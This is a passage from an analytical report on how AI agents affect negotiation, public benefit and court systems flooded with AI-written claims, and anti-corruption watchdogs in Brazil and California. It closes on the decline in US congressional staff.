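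Weaker agents also made worse mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers' agents revealed their budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price. These models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such errors. But the weaker agent's disadvantage came from the difference in ability between the two agents, which can persist while both improve.

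In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had agents trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. In December 2025, each employee told an agent what they wanted to buy and sell, and received $100 to spend. The agents then traded for a week without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

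For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Participants later compared their results from all four versions without knowing which model had represented them in each, and they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

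This was a small trial among volunteers from one company, and they exchanged goods only in the version where everyone had Opus, so nobody lost money to a better agent. Still, people who can't tell when their agent has done badly have no reason to replace it, while a company that negotiates thousands of deals can measure the difference between a good agent and a bad one.

### Who gains most from cheap help

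Optimists think these gaps matter less than whether people get any help at all. In remarks published by Thomson Reuters, Demetrios Karis, who teaches user experience design at Bentley University, compared withholding AI from people without lawyers to withholding life-saving medicine because of possible side effects. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, imagines agents that could negotiate contracts over sums now too small to bother with, or give house buyers cheap bargaining expertise.

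The filing calculation supports them up to a point. An agent adds little for someone with a lawyer in the family, who could already have pursued the $300 claim, but the woman who would have dropped it can expect to gain $82. Poorer people may also have more decisions worth challenging. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats cite a 2024 study that found private insurers' denials of preventive care fell disproportionately on households with lower incomes and less education.

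The court data suggest that cheap help reaches newcomers, but they show less clearly whether the poorest gain most. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of the complaints with signs of AI came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards. Because total filings grew, fee-waiver cases still rose by about 30%, while cases from people who paid rose by about 70%. If AI caused the increase, it brought more poor people to court, but most of the additional plaintiffs were people who could pay the fees.

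A cheap, ordinary agent is likely to help most when a clear rule applies and someone independent decides the case. A tenant with a valid claim to her deposit and dated photographs should win before a competent judge, even if the landlord's agent is much better than hers. She has less protection if the two agents negotiate a settlement, because the landlord's agent then only has to persuade hers that half the deposit is a fair offer.

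## What public offices do when AI-written claims flood in

Thousands of claimants using AI agents can overwhelm a benefits office, because its budget and staffing assume that many people who could apply won't. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. They exclude surges that an office easily absorbs and surges that come entirely from other causes, such as a recession or a new law. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now search the web.

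### Eighty-four cases

Schmitz and colleagues looked for cases in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, including tax, health, courts and freedom of information. A language model with web access suggested 2,288 services that might be seeing a surge. Models then searched for evidence on almost all of these and criticised the results, and Schmitz checked every recommendation to keep or drop a case. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make the request easier to make, some evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source who blamed AI. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Candidates failed mostly because nobody had publicly blamed AI.

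In 60% of the cases, the office received more requests, which Schmitz and colleagues call quantitative flooding. In 90%, the requests became longer or more complex, which they call qualitative flooding. Half of the cases involved both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

In 87% of cases, people used a language model to write legal-sounding text and handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers saw no evidence yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. This may be partly because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a twenty-page letter but not in a form with ten short boxes.

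Services are most exposed when a successful request is worth money or obliges the office to do work, and when the difficulty of applying used to keep the number of requests down. Court claims and tax returns are examples, though tax offices have some protection because each person can file only one return a year.

### How much of the surge AI explains

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources blamed it in the rest. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not responsible, many separate bodies in different countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. But officials read similar news, and an office with a backlog has a reason to name an outside cause, so their mistakes might not be independent. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of those surges began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The researchers make no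 claim about how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused.

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance, are the best-documented example. Claimants pay no court fees and don't need a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload in 2025, but this appears to cover only urgent proceedings in one state, where people ask for a quick temporary order, for example to receive benefits while the main case continues. *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, cites the same legal news site as Schmitz and colleagues for a 55% rise in urgent proceedings in North Rhine-Westphalia. Ordinary lawsuits in that state rose by only 9%, to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026). The same courts received 77,580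 in 2017, well before ChatGPT.

Across Germany, ordinary lawsuits rose 10% and urgent cases 47% in 2025, according to a judges' journal survey reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). The growth continued in the state of Hesse, where 46% more cases arrived in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026* (2026), a report by the state's social appeals court, the Hessisches Landessozialgericht.

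The Hessian figures also suggest that AI is not the only cause. In 2025, cases about basic income for jobseekers rose by 42% and pension cases by 9%, while accident insurance cases did not increase. A chatbot can draft a pension claim as easily as a benefits claim. The appeals court mentions the weak economy and rising living costs, which would affect benefits most. But it also says that few lawyers will take benefits cases for the standard fee, so these claimants may depend more on AI than pensioners do. The courts don't count AI-written filings, so nobody knows how many of the new claimants would have gone to court without a chatbot. There is fairly strong evidence that AI has made submissions longer, since judges can see it on the page, but weaker evidence that it has increased their number.

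Chatbots can also increase demand by telling people where to complain. The European Ombudsman has a team of about 75 to investigate complaints about the European Union's institutions. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, 54% more than in 2024, and that the office said chatbots were referring more people to it. It opened 492 inquiries, 19% more than in 2024, so the number of inquiries per hundred complaints fell from about 18 to about 14. Either more of the complaints were unfounded or outside the Ombudsman's remit, or the staff couldn't take on more inquiries.

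Berlin's data protection authority received 8,436 submissions from January to November 2025, according to heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*, which links the surge to chatbots. Only 2,644 were formal complaints. Most of the people who got in touch wanted advice, and many asked how to find out what data an organisation held about them or how to have it deleted.

Australia's federal government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that the caseload of the Fair Work Commission, the country's workplace tribunal, rose by 40% between 2023–24 and 2024–25, and that the Commission named generative AI as one contributing factor.

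### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office can decide 1,000 claims a month and receives 900. If claims rise by 55%, 1,395 arrive each month and the backlog grows by 395. After a year, 4,740 claims are waiting. If the office deals with them in order, someone who files then will wait nearly five months before anyone looks at her claim.

Longer claims can cause a backlog even if their number stays the same. An office that receives 900 claims a month and can decide 1,000 will fall behind if each claim takes 20% more time, because it can then decide only 833.

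| Situation | Claims received a month | Claims decided a month | Backlog after a year | Wait for a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| 55% more claims | 1,395 | 1,000 | 4,740 | 4.7 months |
| Each claim takes 20% longer | 900 | 833 | 800 | 1 month |
| Both | 1,395 | 833 | 6,740 | 8.1 months |

Responding late also does harm. If the office waits a year before introducing a fee to reduce claims, the fee has to deter 395 claims a month to stop the backlog growing, or 790 to clear it within another year. Deterring 790 would leave only 605 claims a month, a third fewer than the office received before anyone used AI, so the fee would turn away many people who would have filed even without AI.

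German courts have not yet followed this pattern. Hesse's social courts received 19% more cases in 2025, but judges completed 8% more, and the number pending rose by only 485, to 26,254. *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025* reports that filings at that court rose by 11% while its backlog shrank slightly. The courts had some spare capacity because their caseloads had been falling for years. But judges must handle urgent cases first, so a rise in these can delay other cases. In Hesse, the average urgent case took 1.2 months in 2025, down from 1.5, while the average ordinary lawsuit took 20.7 months, up from 20. The change is small, and the larger increase in filings came afterwards.

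### Fees, limits and faster offices

Governments had responded to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases, mostly with narrow measures such as guidance on using AI. They had introduced AI tools in 25% of cases, made requests harder to submit in 17%, and redesigned the service in 15%. Schmitz and colleagues think such responses can stop most flooding, but they expect governments to rely on fees and other barriers because these are the quickest to introduce.

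German officials are considering fees. In November 2026, the state justice ministers called for measures against AI-generated urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", the newspaper taz reported. Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for lawsuits after courts there received complaints of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). Hesse's appeals court argues that people who risk nothing bring hopeless and sometimes absurd cases. It notes that other German courts charge fees and offer legal aid to people who can't afford them.

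A fee would shorten the queue for people who can pay, but it is a poor way to remove weak claims. If filing costs €50, someone with a 40% chance of winning €100 has no financial reason to file, but someone with a 1% chance of winning €10,000 does. Refunding the fee to winners would help the person with the stronger claim, if she could spare €50 in the meantime. Many people who ask a social court for an urgent order can't, and they would have to complete another form to apply for legal aid. Since the courts can't reliably identify AI-written applications, the fee would probably also apply to people who wrote their own.

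Identity checks work better for stopping one person or company from sending hundreds of requests. An office that knows who is filing can limit each person's claims and fill in details it already holds, which saves honest applicants time. But a per-person limit wouldn't help in the queue example if 1,395 different people each filed one claim. Checks can also exclude people without the right documents or a smartphone, and may deter people who fear retaliation from the public body they want information about.

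A length limit would deal with the 300-page complaint. It would take the user of an agent almost no effort to comply, because the agent can cut its own draft to three pages. A person who writes without help may find it harder to be brief, and a complicated medical history may not fit. Limiting the argument but not the supporting evidence would reduce that harm. The charity mySociety suggests encouraging clear, accurate and concise submissions more generally, which would also address invented case law. TNO's *When AI floods government services* (2026) describes a Dutch case in which the municipality and the court both spent a lot of time refuting arguments based on sources that didn't exist.

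Offices can also use AI to work faster. Hesse's appeals court wants software to register cases, check claimants' income, summarise long submissions and verify citations, while judges continue to decide. This could benefit everyone waiting, but people with unusual cases are most at risk if the summary leaves out a decisive fact and the judge never reads the original. An office may also come to depend on one supplier, and many countries restrict automated decisions.

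In the queue example, AI would have to raise the office's output by about 40% to keep up, and by more if claimants then filed additional claims. Brazil's experience suggests that they might. Its courts have used AI since at least 2019 to distribute cases, transcribe hearings, find duplicates and group similar cases, according to Schneier on Security's *Four Ways AI Is Being Used to Strengthen Democracies Worldwide*. The federal supreme court's backlog fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 33 years. But lawyers were using AI as well, and new cases across the courts grew by nearly 40% in five years. One court's backlog is weak evidence of waiting times in the others, and AI may explain only part of the growth in cases. Still, faster courts are more attractive to litigants, so added capacity can bring in more claims.

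Redesigning a service takes longer but can prevent some bad claims. The judges' association says chatbots sometimes tell people to seek an urgent court order before they have applied to the jobcentre for the benefit. A guided form could ask whether they have applied and, if not, send them to the jobcentre. The association wants courts to offer digital access with this kind of help, and Frankfurt's social court is testing a video service in which staff take down a person's claim. Such help would benefit people with little German or legal knowledge. Others could lose out if the court stopped accepting paper or if their problem didn't match any box on the form.

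The most thorough redesign removes the need to claim. TNO suggests that governments could pay some benefits automatically to everyone who qualifies. This would reach people who have never heard of the benefit and wouldn't think to use an agent. Automatic payment works best when the government already holds the relevant facts, such as a child's date of birth, and could miss people with irregular work or no fixed address. It would also cost more than many governments have budgeted, because their budgets assume that some eligible people won't claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. If everyone eligible were paid, the government would have to find more money, reduce the payments or tighten the rules.

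### Private, collective and zero-sum requests

The right response also depends on who benefits when a request succeeds. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* divides requests into three types. A private request, such as a benefit application, helps almost no one but the person who makes it. A collective request, such as a pothole report, also helps others. In a zero-sum process, such as a planning dispute, one person can succeed only if another loses.

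Publishing replies to information requests can reduce the number of repeat requests. If ten residents want to see the same council contract and the council publishes its reply to the first, the other nine don't need to ask. mySociety's WhatDoTheyKnow works this way, and the approach gives Australia an alternative to fees for at least some information requests. But it only works if people find the earlier reply. Ten residents' chatbots could easily draft ten separate requests, so an agent should search for published replies before drafting a new one.

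British rules could help with the remaining requests. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that public bodies can refuse a request that is vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Under the official guidance, whether a request is vexatious depends on its burden, motive and value, not on how it was written. This seems sensible, since a focused request takes no longer to answer if a machine drafted it.

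mySociety recommends that public offices openly choose their criteria for rationing private requests. Britain's Information Commissioner gives priority to complaints with a wider public benefit, and the British Academy, which funds research, uses a partial lottery to choose among grant applications that score above a threshold. A lottery may be fair for grants, but an office can't use one to decide who receives a benefit that the law guarantees.

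An office can also handle many similar claims together. In Hesse, judges and other civil servants believe the state has underpaid them, and thousands could sue over the same legal questions. Richterbund Hessen's *Justiz im Wandel* (2026) describes a proposal by an alliance of their associations to put individual objections on hold while a few test cases go to the highest courts. Each civil servant still files an objection, for which the judges' association supplies a template, but most never need to go to court. The same method could help benefit claimants if a jobcentre had misread a rule in thousands of cases, but it would not help with individual errors such as a caseworker losing a payslip.

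In a zero-sum process, extra AI-written submissions mostly make more work for everyone. The City of Sydney had never received more than 800 submissions on a development application until competing demands on a car park threatened the lease of a go-kart track that uses it. The track's supporters, with help from AI, sent 3,682. According to RadicalxChange, the operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them. Opponents could respond the same way, but both sides would still be competing for the same car park. mySociety advises against treating volume as a measure of public feeling and recommends designing planning so that the parties look for a compromise. Charging fees or adding staff would not solve this problem, because each side would still have a reason to send more than the other.

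### Unclaimed rights or a blocked channel

The surge could mean either that people are finally claiming what the law already gave them, or that weak AI-written claims are blocking the people who most need the claims process.

There is some good evidence for the first. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports figures from a study publicised by German welfare groups. In 2025, about a third of completed lawsuits against jobcentres led to a full or partial correction of the decision. At the earlier objection stage, the office's own errors or omissions decided 51% of successful cases. So there were plenty of wrong decisions to challenge. There was also room for more challenges. The social association VdK (2026) calculates that new social court cases fell by 182,099 between 2010 and 2024, and thinks people had lost trust in the courts. In the first seven months of 2026, urgent cases against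 jobcentres rose by 125%. The study Sell cites suggests that growing financial pressure may be part of the reason, and people under such pressure may well have good claims.

Many judges support the second reading. In Rath's *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (2026), the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warns that AI-driven urgent cases could block the courts. Hesse's appeals court complains that claimants answer its questions late and incompletely, with more AI-generated pages and more false citations. It also complains that they trust the chatbot's legal opinion over the court's. Claimants can therefore lose cases they might have won with a short, accurate letter.

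If more weak claims were arriving, success rates should fall. In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the lawsuits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. But the rate had been 26.3% in 2022, so the fall did not begin with the recent surge. And if Saxony's courts are about as slow as Hesse's, many of the lawsuits decided in 2025 began before the surge. Urgent cases are a better guide because they end within weeks. In Hesse, claimants won fully or partly in 16% of the urgent cases that judges decided in 2025. That is low, but almost half of urgent cases ended without a decision, some because the office conceded, and the court gives no earlier rate for comparison.

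A falling success rate would not show whether claimants are worse off. If an office used to approve 300 of 900 claims a month and now approves 400 of 1,395, the success rate has dropped from 33% to 29%, but 100 more people a month get what they are owed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how long everyone waits, because a tenant who receives her rent support five months late may already have lost her home.

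On present evidence, the first reading describes Germany better. Jobcentres make many mistakes that people can correct by complaining, and the courts are still functioning. Schmitz and colleagues also find moderate strain in most of their cases. Charging a fee as a remedy may harm people with good claims more than the flood does. A woman who writes a two-page application by hand because the jobcentre has stopped her rent payments adds very little to the flood, but she would pay the same fee as someone whose chatbot produced three hundred pages.

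## Agents for journalists, auditors and other watchdogs

People who think a benefits office has cheated them complain to it, but hardly anyone complains about an inflated road contract or a politician's expense claim for a lunch that never happened, because each taxpayer loses a tiny amount and never learns of it. Such cases come to light mainly through watchdogs, which are outside bodies such as newsrooms, campaign groups and independent auditors. Watchdogs usually have more public records than they can read, so AI agents that read records at low cost should help them a great deal.

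### From a payment record to a story

A local newspaper that wants to know whether its city overpays builders could have an agent collect the city's payments, contracts and council minutes. The agent would then match names across these records, the company register and the list of council staff. Matching names is hard because the Ana Souza who owns a building firm may not be the Ana Souza who approves invoices in the roads department. In *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024), Brazilian activists said they lacked the personal data to rule out namesakes or to check who was related to whom.

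Next, the agent flags anomalies, such as a firm that won a contract a week after it was founded. For each one, it gathers evidence such as the contract and invoices, along with any innocent explanation it can find, and passes the file to a reporter. She phones the firm, visits the building site and decides whether the suspicion is justified. If it is, the newspaper publishes a story or refers the case to an auditor or prosecutor.

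An agent can now examine thousands of payments overnight and prepare its findings for a reporter, so the bottleneck is the human check. Brazil's federal auditors had this problem before language models were common. A program called Alice searches new government tenders every day and emails them alerts. *Bots against corruption*, a study of 31 Brazilian anti-corruption tools, reports that auditors complained of overloaded inboxes and did not have enough staff to check every alert. The alerts they did follow up could be valuable, as in the state of Goiás, where Alice's findings led to the suspension of two tenders for a construction project.

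### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a city makes 100,000 payments a year and 500 of them are improper. A detector catches 90% of the improper payments and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Because proper payments are so much more common, it produces 4,975 false alarms (5% of 99,500) and 450 true ones (90% of 500), so only about 8% of its flags are right.

If a reporter needs half an hour for each flag, checking all 5,425 will take her about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Reducing the false alarms would help her much more than catching every improper payment, which would make little difference. A better detector could reduce false alarms, as could an agent that reads the documents behind each flag before a person sees it. The last row of the table shows the result if the agent removes 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly drops 10% of the correct flags.

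| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 500 | 4,975 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 450 | 498 | 47% |
| First detector, then an agent's second check | 405 | 498 | 45% |

The second check cuts the reporter's reading from 5,425 files to about 900, which would take less than three months. This is probably the best argument for adding a modern agent to an older statistical detector. The gain will be smaller if the two tend to make the same mistakes, such as flagging an unusual but legal type of contract.

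The example also shows why a detector's accuracy can be misleading. The first detector classifies about 95% of payments correctly, but 92% of its flags are wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. *Bots against corruption* gives Alice's accuracy as 88% in testing and 74% in later audits, but an auditor can't work out from either figure how many future alerts will be worth reading.

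A newspaper that published all the first detector's flags would make about eleven false accusations for every true one. Even after the second check, more than half of its accusations would be false. People it wrongly accused could sue for defamation, and officials could point to the mistakes to discredit the true stories. Careful wording helps a little, but a reader who sees a politician's name beside the word "suspicious" may well assume the politician did something wrong.

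### Rosie and the lunch receipts

Operação Serenata de Amor (Operation Love Serenade), a Brazilian project that began in 2016, shows what can happen after the detector works. Three friends with computing skills raised money from 1,286 donors, about 30% more than their goal of roughly $17,000. The money paid a team of eight for three months to build Rosie, a bot that checked the expenses of members of the lower house of Congress. Deputies could reclaim meals, fuel, car hire and other work expenses, up to a monthly limit. Staff were checking more than 20,000 claims a month by hand.

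Two of the project's leaders describe the method in the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*. The team studied the expense rules, worked out how a deputy might get around them, and asked what trace each trick would leave in the data. For example, a deputy who claimed for someone else's lunch might appear to have been in two cities at once. Rosie searched for such traces, and for meals that cost far more than usual. The team did not cover the Senate because its written rules were less clear, which made it harder to program tests for breaches.

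In about six months, Rosie flagged more than 8,000 expenses. According to *Empowering political participation through artificial intelligence*, a case study of the project, volunteers and staff reviewed the flags and reported 629 expenses by 216 of the 513 deputies. The team also checked its wording during the review. When one volunteer's analysis called a politician "criminal", a project leader explained that they were dealing in probabilities and should write of suspicious expenses. Odilla and Veloso instead count 587 formal requests about 971 expenses. They add that the requests overwhelmed the small office that handled reimbursements, which began sending standard replies telling the team to ask the politicians themselves. The team got only 62 answers.

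The team then approached the Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, and the prosecution service. It learned that an official case required a loss of at least 10,000 reais (roughly $3,000) or 76,000 reais, depending on the procedure. Rights CoLab's *Operação Serenata de Amor* puts the reported expenses at about $70,000 in total, or a little over $100 each. Combined by deputy, they would still have averaged only about $320.

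The team complained that the thresholds allowed deputies to steal small amounts. But the authorities had a reason for the thresholds, since taking a politician to court cost more than $15,000 by the project leaders' own estimate. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, Rosie's findings were also often insufficient for prosecutors to open a case.

So one of the founders gave Rosie a Twitter account, breaking the team's own rule against naming politicians before they had answered officially. Some deputies now replied, and a few paid money back. The project had already prompted one repayment in 2016, before Rosie was on Twitter, when a deputy returned 727 reais (about $200) claimed for 13 meals in a single day. The project's leaders reported that deputies' spending on meals fell by about 10% after Rosie arrived. They credited public pressure, but the project began amid national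 corruption scandals that could have made deputies more careful anyway.

Interest in Rosie then faded. Twitter's rules on automated accounts stopped it from tagging politicians, and its creators say fewer people responded as a result. Politicians got used to the posts and rarely answered. The project had joined Open Knowledge Brasil, a civic technology organisation, in 2018, but the founders left for other work and the new owner did not make Rosie a priority. By July 2021, 155 regular donors were covering only 62% of the roughly $870 a month the project needed. A volunteer fixed the bot when a memory fault stopped it that year, but few followers noticed when it stopped again on 10 November 2022, and it was still not posting a year later. *Cidadão.AI*, by da Silva and Fassbinder, dates the end of the project to 2019 and blames its dependence on crowdfunding and the exhaustion of its volunteers.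 The bot may have kept running after the group that checked its findings had broken up.

A less automated Brazilian group recovered much more money. Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS) grew out of a salesman's 2013 YouTube tutorial on checking politicians' expenses. Volunteers checked whether companies that politicians had paid were real by visiting their addresses. An official at the Court of Accounts advised the founder to report many cases together, because the court was likely to shelve a single one, so the group reported 20 politicians at once. The official also knew a journalist, and a popular Sunday television programme covered the findings.

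By OPS's own calculation, its work has led politicians to repay 6.22 million reais, about $1.2 million. Odilla and Veloso report that some were convicted and one went to jail. OPS's larger cases, such as car hire from shell companies, were probably more attractive to prosecutors than lunches. Unlike Rosie, OPS also had people who knocked on doors and a television audience of millions. Its founder leaves part of the work to volunteers because he wants citizens to take part.

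### Tips for reporters in California

Digital Democracy, a project of the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, uses AI to find stories rather than to accuse people. It collects every word spoken in the California legislature's public hearings, along with bills, votes and donations. According to JournalismAI's *CalMatters*, AI transcribes the hearings, and student workers check the transcripts and identify the speakers. Identifying the speakers is the matching step again, and it is needed because a reporter can do little with a quotation unless she knows which interest group the speaker represents.

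Anyone can search the database, but the AI's suggestions go only to journalists, in "tip sheets" that list anomalies such as a changed position after a large donation. "They are notes. They are not facts," said Neil Chase, CalMatters' chief executive. A false alarm therefore wastes a reporter's time but does not publicly accuse anyone.

CalMatters found that Democrats, who dominate the California legislature, had voted "no" less than 1% of the time in about a million votes, according to its entry for the Online Journalism Awards. Lawmakers often stop a bill by not voting on it, so constituents have no vote against it to object to. In the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics* (2026), the reporter Ryan Sabalow described a wildfire liability bill that died in committee. CalMatters' database quickly showed that the committee's members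 had received millions of dollars from oil industry unions that opposed the bill. But unions may donate to politicians who already agree with them, so the money alone does not explain the vote. Sabalow said reporters still need sources who know what happened behind the scenes.

CalMatters had trained more than 60 outside reporters to use the system by the time JournalismAI described it, and local CBS stations have built investigations on the data. The system has had less effect on lawmakers. In an article about its award nominations, CalMatters says that lawmakers were still dodging difficult votes a year after its first investigation, though several promised to do better. Journalists can check whether they keep those promises by counting missing votes in future sessions.

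### Seventeen agents and no answer key

Cidadão.AI, a newer Brazilian system, lets people ask about government spending in ordinary language. Its designers, da Silva and Fassbinder, divided the work among 17 agents, most of them named after Brazilian historical figures. In a sample run, a user asks whether anything is suspicious about the health ministry's largest contracts in 2025. One agent breaks the question into tasks, and another, Bonifácio, fetches 847 records. Zumbi, the anomaly detector, flags three of them, including a contract worth 340% more than the supplier's average and one that lasted only three days. Drummond then writes an answer suited to the user. The run takes 3.2 seconds.

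This shows that the parts work together, but not that anything was wrong with the three contracts. A three-day contract could be legitimate, for example to hire equipment for a conference. The designers had no access to a set of real contracts that auditors had already judged, which they would need to measure how often the flags are right. They tested the detector on artificial data with planted anomalies. A detector can do well on such a test and still miss real fraud, because real offenders try to make their contracts look normal.

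Thirty-two people tried the system over four weeks and left comments, but they did not fill in a standard questionnaire. They found it easier to use than official transparency websites, which fewer than 5% of Brazilians have ever visited. The designers do not claim that any official changed a decision because of it. Rosie's developers faced a similar gap between building a working system and getting an official response, but they tested whether they could get one by sending their findings to Congress.

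### Money missing from the data

An agent that searches records for anomalies can also give a confident wrong answer because most of the records are missing. Governments are sometimes accused of "openwashing", or taking credit for openness while changing little. In *Openwashing by Architecture*, Peixoto (2026) argues that openwashing can occur through the design of the data itself.

Peixoto, who co-wrote the study of 23 complaint platforms, built an AI tool to query the open budget data of a Latin American country he calls the Republic of Apertura. When he asked about one oversight institution, the tool retrieved several hundred budget lines, added them up by year and drew clean charts. Nothing in the data indicated that it was incomplete, but the total for the latest year was about a fifth of the institution's real budget, which he reconstructed from parliamentary testimony, press reports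 and the institution's own audit documents.

Suppose the institution has a budget of 100 million and the open data lists 20 million, of which it has spent 19 million. An agent that treats the data as complete will report that the institution has spent 95% of its budget. That percentage looks healthy, so nobody has a reason to check it, even though the agent has no data on the other 80 million.

A finance ministry website had fuller figures, but only in interactive charts without the detailed data behind them. Current agents can click through charts, so they could get a total to compare with the open data, but they could not see which payments made up the difference. Peixoto thinks such gaps survived partly because few people had the skills to query the data, and those who did usually knew enough to check it against other sources. AI gives many more people access to the data without giving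 them that knowledge.

Peixoto suggests that governments publish what share of their records each dataset contains and which spending it leaves out. They should also have to reconcile the data with their internal accounts. Agents should check every total against at least one independent source, such as an audit report. He admits that this is expensive and hard to automate, so AI will save watchdogs less than its promoters claim.

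Peixoto's test covered one institution in a country he does not name, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. He also needed the other documents to see the gap, so the AI tool did not find it by itself. But once a watchdog has found such a gap, an agent can repeat the comparison every year and for every ministry. It can also check the donors who fund open-data projects, whom Peixoto wants watchdogs to examine too.

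### How officials may adapt

If agents make public records more revealing, officials will have more reason to keep fewer records or publish them in less usable forms. They can discuss a contract by telephone, publish a spreadsheet as a blurred scan, or block automated access. In October 2025, da Silva and Fassbinder tested 41 documented data connections on Brazil's federal transparency website and were refused access to 32. They attributed the refusals to restrictive policy and used files downloaded earlier instead. So far there is little direct evidence that officials are keeping fewer records because of AI, and California's lawmakers were already avoiding recorded votes before the tip sheets existed.

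Officials can't easily stop keeping some records because they need them too. For example, a deputy who doesn't submit a receipt isn't reimbursed. Where the law requires a record, its absence can be evidence, as CalMatters showed by counting votes that lawmakers didn't cast. A watchdog can therefore ask its agent to list the documents that should exist for each contract and report any that are missing. This works only if there are rules on what officials must record.

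Officials can also keep good records and learn to stay below the detector's thresholds. Rosie's code was public, so a deputy's assistant could in principle have worked out which dinners it would flag and split an expensive one between two receipts. Secret code would have made this harder, but because the code was public, a developer could invite a critic on Twitter who accused the project of left-wing bias to find the bias in the code. One compromise is to publish the method and keep the exact thresholds private, perhaps letting an outside reviewer inspect them.

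### What a watchdog needs besides an agent

A legal right to records matters more as officials find ways to withhold them. Platforms can cut off access to the data they control, and a government may do the same unless a law prevents it. The law also has to produce usable answers, which the Serenata team mostly didn't get. Open Knowledge Brasil's later project, Querido Diário (Dear Diary), collects the official gazettes where local governments have to publish their decisions. Sanders and Schneier report in *Rewiring Democracy* that the project has put gazettes from 469 municipalities, home to about a third of Brazilians, into one searchable database.

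Reporters still have to investigate what a database match means. In 2024, floods in the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul killed at least 160 people. Journalists at The Intercept used the database Querido Diário to establish that the chief inspector of a flood-protection contractor's work had later joined the contractor's leadership. The database could show both appointments, but the journalists had to find out whether the appointments were connected to the failure of the defences. An investigation concluded that the flood was an act of nature, though it noted failures in floodgates, pumps and dikes.

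Watchdogs also need protection from the people they name. Both Brazilian expense projects took legal advice to avoid defamation claims. Some early members of the Serenata team kept their passports at hand and memorised escape routes. OPS's founder had to spend time answering politicians' formal complaints, and OPS members thought volunteers in small towns were in the most danger. An agent can help the lawyer who checks a draft by linking every sentence to a document, but the cost of a lawsuit can ruin a small group even if it wins. Insurance, a legal defence fund or a partnership with a large newsroom may therefore help a small watchdog more than a better detector would.

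Finally, the people who act on the findings need different kinds of evidence. A prosecutor may need proof that one person caused a large loss, whereas an editor may prefer a hundred small claims that reveal a pattern, so it makes sense to ask them before building the detector. If the Serenata team had known about the 10,000-real threshold at the start, it could have sent the lunch claims to journalists and programmed Rosie to look for larger frauds for prosecutors.

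## Agents for legislatures and oversight bodies

Oversight bodies have more leverage than newspapers because the law gives them authority to examine the executive. A ministry may refuse a newspaper's request for records missing from its accounts, but a legislative committee can summon officials and threaten an agency's budget. Inspectors general, the auditors who work inside American agencies, can go through their agency's files. But these bodies have far more records than their staff can read, so AI agents could help them at least as much as they help journalists.

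### How Congress fell behind

Petersen's *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* counts 8,831 people working for the US House in 1977 and 9,247 in 2023, an increase of less than 5% in 46 years. Many jobs moved from committees to members' personal offices, which spend much of their time on letters, press and constituents' problems. Committees, where most of the subject experts work, shrank from more than 2,000 staff in 1978 to 1,170 in 2023. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that House staffing began to fall again in 2025 and that offices are replacing permanent junior staff with interns. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and campaign group, attributes the long decline at Congress and its support agencies mainly to Congress cutting its own budget.

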